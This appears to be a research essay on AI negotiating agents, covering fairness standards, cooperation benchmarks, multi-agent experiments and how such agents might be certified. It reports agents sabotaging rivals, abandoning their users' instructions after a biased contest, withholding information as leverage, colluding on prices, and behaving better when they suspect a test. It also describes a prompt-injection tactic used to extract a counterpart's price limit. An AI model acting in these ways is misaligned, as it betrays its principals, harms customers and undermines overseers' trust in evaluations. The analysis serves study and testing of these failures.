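In the worst pairing, making one program flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which program was made flexible. Swapping the two programs' standards also raised it, to 0.92, probably because each program then followed the standard that favoured its counterpart, so neither took more than the other would allow. Different standards seem to lower the score most when each program follows the one that favours it.

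The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. Stastny and colleagues discarded some training runs, including those in which a program meant to maximise the total learned the equal outcome instead. The programs also could not talk to each other, whereas language models can explain their standards and propose compromises. Language models may also start with similar standards. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work by Bhattacharya and colleagues which found that fairness in language models' bargaining comes from pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. It also cites the *Deal or No Deal?* experiments as evidence that later training to maximise one's own reward can destroy this fairness. Companies that train agents to win could therefore weaken a standard that their models shared.

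### Flexible agents are easier to exploit

Suppose the first player's agent asks for X but accepts Y if the counterpart insists on it. If half of its counterparts insist on X and half insist on Y, the agent averages 3.5, while one that always insists on X averages 2.5. Being willing to accept Y never lowers an agent's score when its counterparts' behaviour is fixed.

The result reverses when the counterpart knows how the agent behaves. The counterpart will insist on Y against the flexible agent, which then gets 2. Against the stubborn agent, the counterpart will accept X because 1 is better than nothing, and the stubborn agent gets 5. Each principal therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents will fail to agree and get nothing.

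Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off between avoiding exploitation and cooperating robustly extends beyond their programs. Suppose X and Y are both equilibria, and each agent follows the strategy for the option it prefers. The first agent cannot get more than 2, its payoff when both play Y. If its X strategy earned more than that against a counterpart playing Y, it would have a reason to switch from Y, and Y would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent cannot get more than 1, its payoff when both play X. If the first agent gives way so that the second gets 2, a counterpart that would have accepted X has a reason to insist on Y. The agents cannot escape this limit by sending messages.

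The first agent could compromise by giving way to a stubborn counterpart some of the time, say 40%. The counterpart would then get 0.8 on average by insisting on Y, so it would still do better by accepting X, which gives it 1. If it insisted anyway, both sides would average 0.8 instead of nothing. This works only if counterparts know about the 40% and believe it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) recommends partial cooperation of this general kind when agents have different notions of fairness, along with punishments that are proportionate rather than permanent.

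### The case for expecting agreement

Failure to agree is wasteful, so capable agents have a reason to avoid it. They could write contracts, exchange proof of their claims or agree in advance on how to settle disputes. Some experiments have given agents contracts and mediators for this purpose.

One proposal, the *safe Pareto improvement*, does not require the parties to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines it as a change to how agents bargain that makes every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two firms could bind their agents to replace any future lawsuit with a cheaper arbitration that has the same expected result. Each agent could still make the demands it would have made before.

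Reducing the harm from a breakdown in negotiations might make both sides more stubborn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* therefore describes such improvements as commitments that raise the payoffs while keeping the game strategically equivalent to the original.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* goes further and argues that agents who are transparent enough to each other have selfish reasons to adopt such strategies. If everyone adopts them, each side gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least. In the earlier example, the first agent would get at least 2 and the second at least 1, even if they never agree on a standard.

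The argument depends on agents being able to verify how the others make decisions, for instance by inspecting their source code. A shopper's agent usually cannot inspect the seller's agent. Transparency can also make aggressive commitments more effective, since Schelling's buyer gains from his bet only if the seller can see it. DiGiovanni accepts that agents or people might lock in commitments that rule out a safe improvement before anyone proposes one.

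For this reason, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers cannot safely leave the problem to future AI systems. It suggests that developers could instead build separate systems that are compatible with each other.

### What a benchmark would have to include

A benchmark can detect these failures only if it includes negotiations where reasonable standards favor different efficient outcomes. Haggling over one price is a poor test because equalizing the two sides' gains and maximizing their product, as Nash proposed, both select the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits, and the sum of the gains is the same at every price. Games like the choice between X and Y would be more revealing, as long as the rules limit side payments.

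The counterparts should be agents that other developers trained separately. In mirror-play, both agents probably share a standard, so the problem may never appear. The tested agent should also play both roles, since swapping roles changed the score from 0.12 to 0.92 in the Coin Game. Some counterparts should learn from earlier rounds which agents give way. With only fixed counterparts, the benchmark would reward flexibility without measuring how easily others can exploit it.

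Agents also need a way to commit or make threats, such as a command that permanently rules out any price above $17,000. A delay before the other side sees the commitment would recreate Schelling's exchange of letters. With the binding offers in Bergemann and colleagues' benchmark, an agent must honour the price it offers but can make a better offer later, so these offers do not provide this kind of commitment.

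When a negotiation fails, researchers could find the cause by repeating it with one obstacle removed. They could reveal both sides' payoffs, enforce every promise, disable the command for making commitments, or give both agents the same standard of fairness. If the agents agree only when they share a standard, for example, the likely cause is normative disagreement, and training them to estimate each other's limits would not help.

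## Are more capable models more cooperative?

Some bargaining failures are unrelated to fairness. The parties may agree on the best outcome for the group but not reach it, because each does better by leaving the effort to others. Economists call this a *social dilemma*. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. The table lists the first player's points, then the second player's.

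| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who each pursue their own points therefore get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

Cooperating in a social dilemma is different from bargaining well. Players in a social dilemma choose separately and cannot hold each other to a promise, whereas a negotiated deal takes effect only when both sides accept it, and then usually binds them. An agent that always cooperates may negotiate poorly because it gives away too much, and a hard bargainer may keep every agreement it makes.

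### Free-riding in a public goods game

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play one for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The software then increased the fund by 60% and divided it equally among all seven. If every agent contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute everything, it ends up with about 47 and the others with about 27 each.

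Before each round, the agents also chose between two groups, each with its own fund. In one group, every member got 20 extra tokens, which it could keep or spend to reward or punish other members.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
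| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All five contributed less than the four conventional models. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

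But the results don't show that reasoning causes free-riding. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6 as its reasoning effort increased, although the high-effort version and o1-preview had only one run each. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in that company's training could explain the gap.

The instructions gave the agents no goal, so each model had to assume one. O1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, while Llama 3.3 wrote about maximising the project's earnings. The experiment therefore measures what a model does when nobody has told it whose interests to serve. An AI negotiator normally has a principal and instructions, so this default behaviour may matter less in negotiation.

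### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied agents that shared a goal and lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information, and each agent had two tasks at a time that required four pieces apiece. Over 20 rounds, the agents could ask each other for pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks. Each agent earned money only from its own tasks but was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

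A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed 204 tasks. The table shows the models' results as a percentage of that number. In the last two columns, software replaced the agents in one half of the exchange, either by sending every necessary request or by answering every request an agent sent.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
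| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

These results in the normal game had a correlation of 0.16 with the models' general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which model's answers people prefer. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment gives no good evidence that capability helps or hurts. O3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, did best.

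The automated versions were meant to distinguish agents that could not do the task from agents that would not help. O3 reached 95% when software answered its requests but only 15% when its job was to answer others, so it evidently understood the task. Its private notes suggest that it was unwilling to help. About 39% of them contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", treating the task as a negotiation although there was nothing to negotiate.

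The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to cooperate is weaker. In the normal game, it answered about 95% of the requests it received. It fell from 50% to 17% when requests were made automatically, though this should help an agent or at worst make no difference. The number of requests may have overwhelmed it, which would be a failure of ability.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects. A $1,000 bonus for each piece shared, a tenth of a task's value, raised o3's result to about 49% of the optimum. Telling the agents in plain steps to ask, share and submit doubled GPT-5 mini's result. A model's score in this game therefore does not reliably predict how it would behave under different instructions.

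### Longer memories

Stronger models can usually handle longer records of past play, which ought to help an agent recognise a reliable partner. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models and four social dilemmas. Two or three copies of a model played the same game for up to 500 rounds, with instructions to maximise their long-term reward. Each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, and the agents could see between 0 and 80 of the previous rounds.

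Most models rarely cooperated when they could see no previous rounds. Cooperation usually peaked when they could see a few, and in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game it then declined as the history grew. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds of history and 21% with 80, but Mistral 7B's rate in a trust game fell only from 38% to 35%.

Which model looks more cooperative can depend on the game. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it had any history, but in the public goods game its cooperation rate with 80 rounds was 4%, about the same as the smaller model's 5%.

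The content of the record contributed more to the decline than its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented cooperative rounds, and most of the lost cooperation returned. A real history contains old defections, and the agents' written reasoning often focused on them. Removing that reasoning generally made the decline smaller. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it, but that comparison comes from the game in which the model performed worst.

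The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about future rounds of the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 17% to 96% in a different game. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding hardly changed, so training can alter how much a model cooperates without making it more capable. It is less clear whether the model learned foresight, because 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation.

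### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, took a different approach. They told every model to maximise its own points and then changed the rules so that cooperating could serve that goal. Their benchmark uses four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs shown at the start of this section.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players get 1.5 points each if all contribute and 1 each if none do. A player who alone refuses to contribute gets 2.
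- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If the second player keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the lower bidder also gets a bonus of 2 and the higher bidder pays a penalty of 2. Both would do well by naming 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, and repeated undercutting leads to 2.

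The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every model played with every other model and with copies of itself, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

When the models played each game once under its ordinary rules, all except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models without reasoning defected as consistently as those with it, which is further evidence that reasoning alone doesn't explain the defection. Defecting also followed the instructions correctly, because an agent told to maximise its own points in a single Prisoner's Dilemma should defect.

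The researchers then tested four *mechanisms*, or additions to the rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how each one works.

With repetition, the same two players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. Suppose each will cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2 points a round for an average of five rounds, or 10 in total. Defecting immediately earns 3 points in the first round and 1 point a round for an average of four more rounds, or 7 in total.

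**Reputation.** Players get a new partner every round but can see what that partner did in recent rounds. Later partners may therefore be less generous to a player who defects. In an extended version, players also see the records of their partner's previous partners.

Players may delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that player's behalf. Nobody can exploit a player who delegates, so delegating is never worse than deciding alone.

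**Contracts** let players agree to transfer points depending on what they do. If a defector must give the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, so it is always the better choice.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms if future rounds are likely enough and, for reputation, players see the extended records. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't establish whether real models will reach the cooperative one.

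The next table shows each model's average points over the four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Mechanism | All models | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
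| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

These numbers measure a model's own earnings, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean it cooperated. GPT-4o scored below zero without a mechanism because it cooperated with players who then took advantage of it. The average over all models is a better measure of cooperation, and by that measure contracts and mediation worked best.

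Capability seems to have helped most with mediation. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly the best choice, and GPT-4o sometimes made its choice at random to stay unpredictable. Under the reputation mechanisms, by contrast, Qwen earned the most. The models used their partners' records badly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record.

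Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the ranking arises because contracts and mediators state plainly what each choice will lead to, whereas a player has to work out what a partner's past behaviour means. The ranking might change if the agents could first agree on how to judge each other's records. CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Without a mechanism, this drove out GPT-4o and lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to at least 0.99. Competition between models can therefore reduce or increase cooperation, depending on the rules. The simulation did not test what would happen if somebody introduced an agent designed to exploit the surviving models, which would be possible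 in a market open to new ones.

### Contracts turn a dilemma into a negotiation

Contracts connect cooperation to bargaining because the agents have to agree on who pays whom. In an example from CoopEval, one agent can take 1 point for itself or give the other agent 10 points and get nothing. Without a contract, it takes the 1 point. If the other agent offers to pay it 5 points for helping, both end up with 5.

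The payment need not be 5. The helper gains from any payment above 1, and the other agent gains from any payment below 10, so the zone of possible agreement runs from 1 to 10, and the choice of payment divides a surplus of 9 points. The contract solves the dilemma but creates an ordinary distributive negotiation, in which the agents can again suffer from normative disagreement.

The scores above 1 in the table's last row may partly reflect this kind of value claiming. Full cooperation without side payments gives a player a score of 1, so the two Gemini models must have received payments or exploited partners who cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it could be too nice to occasional defectors.

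CoopEval tests only a small part of this negotiation. Each agent proposes one contract, with no counter-offers. The agents then vote on the proposals and play under the winning contract if everyone accepts it. At least one proposal usually won everyone's approval, but the models sometimes had trouble designing a good one. In the Trust Game, most models' proposals made cooperation an equilibrium only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude. The software also enforces every payment, so the test leaves out the broken promises that prevent many real agreements.

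### Working together and fighting over a task

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments closer to office work. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among them. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Mythos 5 agents were therefore much better at pooling information when they had the same goal.

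Another experiment gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. Every model in the experiment quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended either with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement.

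Anthropic argues that willingness to cooperate is separate from other abilities, because agents running on its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. But final outcomes improved greatly from the older models to Mythos 5. Since the models also differ in their training, greater capability may not explain the improvement.

Some of the truces were arguably disloyal to the agents' users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The tasks were incompatible, so the agents had to disappoint at least two users, but they had no authority to choose which ones. In many of the other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to step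 in.

Tests that use only copies of one model can also be a poor guide to how a mixed group would behave. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment. A mixture of models might have avoided this.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The payoff table of a social dilemma lists payoffs only for the players. If their choices also affect other people, what is best for the players may be bad overall. Price-fixing is the standard example. Competing sellers cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other, but customers depend on that defection for lower prices.

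Suppose several sellers can buy a product for $10. Five customers would pay up to $20 for it and five would pay up to $13. Competition pushes the price down to about $10, so the customers gain 5 × $10 + 5 × $3 = $65. If the sellers agree to charge $18, only the first five customers buy. The sellers make $40 and those customers gain $10, so the total gain falls from $65 to $50 and most of it goes to the sellers.

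Anthropic tested a market of this kind with three to eight agents, each buying at the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. The test for collusion is how far prices stay above cost, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price.

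Agents can also collude without fixing a price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) examines market division, where firms avoid competing by specialising in different products. This would particularly hurt a buyer's agent, because even a skilled negotiator can do little with no rival seller and a poor walk-away value. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that agents running on Claude also formed a cartel in a vending business.

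Even a team with a legitimate purpose can harm outsiders. Anthropic compared teams of agents with single agents in a model consultancy and a model software company, and found the teams' solutions more effective but less ethical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

The mechanisms that worked in CoopEval could also help a cartel. Repeated contact lets sellers punish anyone who cuts prices, and a contract could compensate sellers who lose sales by keeping prices high. A benchmark that rewards agents for cooperating therefore needs to count the effects on everyone, including customers and the agents' own principals.

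### Do good bargainers cooperate more?

None of these studies also scores its models on negotiation, so they cannot directly answer this question. However, a few models appear in separate studies of negotiation and cooperation. In Bergemann and colleagues' price negotiations, o3 was a much stronger buyer than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But o3 was much less helpful when Yadav and colleagues automated the requests for information, reaching only 15% of the optimum compared with 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

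The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less clear. GPT-5.2 was the better negotiator in PieArena. In CoopEval, it earned more than Claude with contracts, though well within the margin of error, and less with repetition and mediation. Earning more points also isn't the same as cooperating more.

Two pairs of models are too few to establish a general relationship, especially when the studies used different instructions and settings. A direct comparison would use the same models in both a negotiation and a social dilemma, with the same stated goal in each. It would also need many more models than any of these studies used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 29 models, and versions of the same model would not be fully independent data points.

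## What would it take to certify an AI negotiator?

Certifying an agent means claiming that it meets a minimum standard under stated conditions, while a leaderboard only ranks agents against each other. Somebody deciding whether to let an agent sell their car mostly wants to know whether it is good enough, and its rank doesn't show that. The top agent may still be too weak to use, as in Lei's car-selling test, where the best language model barely beat random offers. An agent can also drop from third place to tenth because stronger models have joined, even though it bargains as well as before.

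### The comparison with stockbrokers

In its report on the Project Swap book exchange, Anthropic compares AI agents with people who act for clients, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

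The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, sets exams that test what people know before they start work. Its "best execution" rule then requires brokers to seek a good price for clients on every order. A benchmark resembles the exams. It does not oblige the company behind an agent to keep checking the prices its customers actually get.

Best execution is also easier to check for shares than it would be for most things an agent might haggle over, such as a used bike or a salary, which have no published quotation to check a deal against. Stock exchanges publish prices, and Rule 611 requires trading venues to have policies against filling orders at worse prices than the protected quotations available elsewhere. According to Mondaq's *FINRA Requests Industry Input On The Future Of Best Execution* (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed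 to abolish that rule. FINRA is reconsidering its own guidance in response, and one of its questions concerns generative AI.

A broker also remains the same person from one year to the next, and a regulator can fine or bar them. But a company can copy an agent a million times, change it overnight or relaunch it under a new name, so it would make more sense to license the company, which can pay a fine, and certify each version of the agent separately.

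### Signed mandates and negotiating norms

*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (Financial Times, 2026) describes Anthropic's consultations with law firms. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the company is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. One idea is to give the agent a digitally signed document that verifies the user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney, and Loupia compares it to the mandate in article 1984 of the French Civil Code, by which one person authorises another to act in their name.

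A signed mandate could settle some disputes about an agent's authority. If the agent agrees to buy a piano for $1,100 and the mandate allows at most $1,000, the buyer can show that the agent exceeded its instructions. But the buyer cannot tell from the mandate whether the agent would have paid $1,000 for a piano it could have bought for $700.

The mandate could even make the price worse, because a seller's agent that can read all of it will see the $1,000 limit and aim for it. The mandate would therefore need a public part, showing that the buyer's agent may buy a piano for this person, and a private part with the limit. The buyer's agent could give the seller a cryptographic fingerprint of the private part, which reveals nothing useful during the talks but lets a court check later that nobody altered the limit.

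Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should distrust other agents without becoming paranoid. Both can be measured, but measuring distrust requires two rates, how often the agent refuses frauds and how often it refuses honest parties. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers are frauds, and an agent refuses to deal with 90% of the frauds and 10% of the honest sellers. It turns away 45 frauds and 95 honest sellers, so about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes. The agent would score 90% on a test that contained only frauds, and none of these mistakes would show up.

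The conflict between loyalty and decency may be milder than it seems. Realtid reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones in Michelle Vaccaro's 180,000 negotiations, though ruthless agents did slightly better in the book exchange. Neither result gives a company much reason to build a ruthless negotiator.

### What laws and standards already cover

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Anthropic's April 2026 statement that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong for contract law. The law can hold someone to a bad deal that their agent made, but it does not require the agent to negotiate competently.

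Standards for AI mostly concern properties other than bargaining skill. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation obtain a certificate for the way it manages AI, but the certificate is not evidence of how well a particular agent bargains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, with security and interoperability as its main aims. The EU's AI Act comes closer to certification, because providers of "high-risk" systems must show that the systems meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. An employer's agent that settles pay might count as high-risk because the Act's list includes decisions about terms of employment, but the list does not include bargaining over the price of a sofa. None of these sets a minimum level of bargaining skill.

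### A specimen certificate

The measures in existing benchmarks are enough to draft a certificate. It should first state its scope, such as "this model version, with these instructions and tools, buying household goods for up to $500 by text message in English, valid for six months". The pass marks below are illustrative. Someone would have to choose the real ones by weighing the harm of certifying a bad agent against the benefit lost by excluding a useful one.

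| Part | Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the principal's limits | 1,000 negotiations over unpublished scenarios, some with strong pressure to exceed the limit | At most 4 with an offer or acceptance beyond the limit |
| Exit discipline | 300 negotiations with no acceptable deal and 300 with a very narrow range of acceptable prices | Leaves before the deadline in 80% of the first group and closes 80% of the second |
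| Surplus efficiency | 1,000 negotiations in each role where a deal is possible | At least 0.50 as buyer and as seller, after allowing for the margin of error |
| Honesty | A judge model flags statements in all the logs; people check the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest | At most 4 negotiations in 1,000 with an invented fact; bluffs reported separately |
| Grasp of the client's wishes | Interviews with 200 people, who then choose between pairs of possible deals | Predicts at least 75% of their choices |
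| Unfamiliar and hostile counterparts | Repeats with people, other developers' models and programs that lie or learn the agent's habits | The same marks for limits and honesty; surplus reported for each group |

An agent should have to pass each part separately. If scores were averaged, a high surplus could make up for breaking the client's limit, which few clients would accept. Testing exit discipline requires two groups of negotiations because an agent that always walked away would get full marks on the first.

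A surplus efficiency of 0.50 is a modest requirement. In the main results of TERMS-Bench, all twelve recent models scored above it, while GPT-4o mini and the three simple rules scored below. But a score is meaningful only relative to the simulated counterpart used in the test. A tougher counterpart would lower every score, so the certificate has to name the counterpart.

Honesty would be the hardest part to score. PieArena's lie rates include bluffs about price, so it is unclear how many models would pass a rule that banned only invented facts.

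The hostile counterparts should also try *prompt injection*, which means hiding an instruction in a message in the hope that the other model will obey it. For example, a seller describing the piano might add that the buyer's agent must now state its maximum price. One agent in Vaccaro's experiments used this tactic to try to get private information from the other side, and Loupia reports that an agent using it was among the most effective in an MIT contest between negotiating agents. Testing an agent only against counterparts that haggle over price would not reveal whether it is vulnerable to prompt injection.

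Understanding the client's wishes differs from the other parts because a general certificate can give only an average over many people, and an agent that understands most clients may still misunderstand this one. The agent could instead take a short test with each client before it starts to negotiate. The client picks the deal they prefer from each of ten pairs, and the agent tries to predict the choices. If the pass mark is eight out of ten and the choices are independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time passes in 93% of cases. One that is right 61% of the time, as Anthropic's agents were with pairs of books, passes in 18%, and one that guesses at random passes in 5%. An agent that fails can ask more questions and try again with new pairs.

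### How many clean runs are enough?

No violations in a test does not mean that the agent never commits any. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record in *n* independent negotiations is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system completes *n* negotiations without a failure, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which a clean run of that length would have a 5% chance of occurring. For 300 negotiations, the bound is 0.99%. It is roughly 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean negotiations.

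A 1% violation rate may be tolerable for an agent that buys one sofa, but a company whose agent makes 10,000 purchases a year could have 100 violations and still be within the bound.

Requiring a perfect record also fails many good agents. An agent that breaks its limit once in 1,000 negotiations on average has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 300. Allowing one violation in 300 would raise the upper bound on the violation rate to about 1.6%, so the tester also needs more runs. With 1,000 negotiations, the tester can allow up to four violations and still keep the bound below 1%, and the same agent then passes more than 99% of the time. The first pass mark in the table is based on this calculation.

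All this assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and repeats each ten times. If the agent always behaves the same way in the same scenario, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Changing the names and prices helps only if those changes could affect what the agent does. Most of the effort in a serious test would therefore go into writing varied scenarios, since running them costs little when the counterpart is software. Runs with human counterparts are expensive, so certifiers might have to accept a much looser bound for them.

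Repeated attempts also make a clean record weaker evidence. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of a clean record in 300 runs. If a developer submits 20 slightly different versions with that same rate, the chance that at least one gets a clean record is about 63%. Human candidates must wait before retaking an exam, and *FINRA cuts exam retake waiting periods for aspiring brokers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA will shorten those waits from January 2027. A developer can produce a new version in an afternoon, so a waiting period would achieve little unless the certifier also counted and published the attempts and required more runs after each failure.

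### How a certificate can mislead

Once a benchmark is public, its scenarios can end up in the training data for new models, and developers can also train on them deliberately. Randomising the prices helps only partly, because an agent can learn the rule that generates them. A certifier could keep a second set of scenarios secret, use each one only a few times, and compare the results with those on the public set. A much higher score on the public set would suggest that the agent had learned that test.

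Small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the choice of model, as different reasoning instructions did in the sports-complex game. The certificate therefore has to cover the model, instructions and tools together. This is difficult for consumer agents because every user adds their own instructions. The test could use a wide sample of real users' instructions, including contradictory and badly written ones.

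Updates are a bigger practical problem. A company may replace the model behind an agent without changing the product's name, and the new model may be better on average but worse at keeping to a budget. One solution is to have the certificate lapse whenever the model changes and to repeat the automated tests, which could take hours. Rewording the instructions might require only a smaller sample. Someone has to decide which changes count as small, and the company will usually prefer to put its own in that category.

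Language models' reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks like a test. A model that behaves better in situations it identifies as tests will earn a certificate that its ordinary conduct doesn't justify. More realistic scenarios reduce this problem, but a random sample of logs from real negotiations, taken with the clients' consent, is a better check. If 2% of all the logs contain a violation, a sample of 300 has only a 0.2% chance of including none of them. The auditor can see breaches of the client's own limit in real logs, but often won't know the counterpart's limit and so cannot calculate surplus efficiency.

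Even an agent that never changes can get worse results over time, because the other side learns. A car dealer could obtain a copy of a certified agent, bargain with it thousands of times to find out which phrases make it concede, and then use those phrases on every customer who uses that agent. The more popular the agent, the more worthwhile this is, because all its copies share the same weaknesses, unlike human brokers. Part of the test should therefore use a counterpart that has had time to practise against the agent, and the certificate should expire.

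Testing agents one at a time also misses what they do in groups, such as the collusion among Anthropic's selling agents. The company points out that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. An annual review would find a fault in a popular agent only after millions of deals, so the certifier would need the power to suspend a certificate within hours.

### Checking the messages instead

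Some of these problems arise because the certificate is a prediction about future behaviour. The alternative is to check each negotiation while it happens. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes this for agents that communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google announced in 2025. A2A covers how agents find each other, delegate tasks and exchange messages, but not whether their offers make sense.

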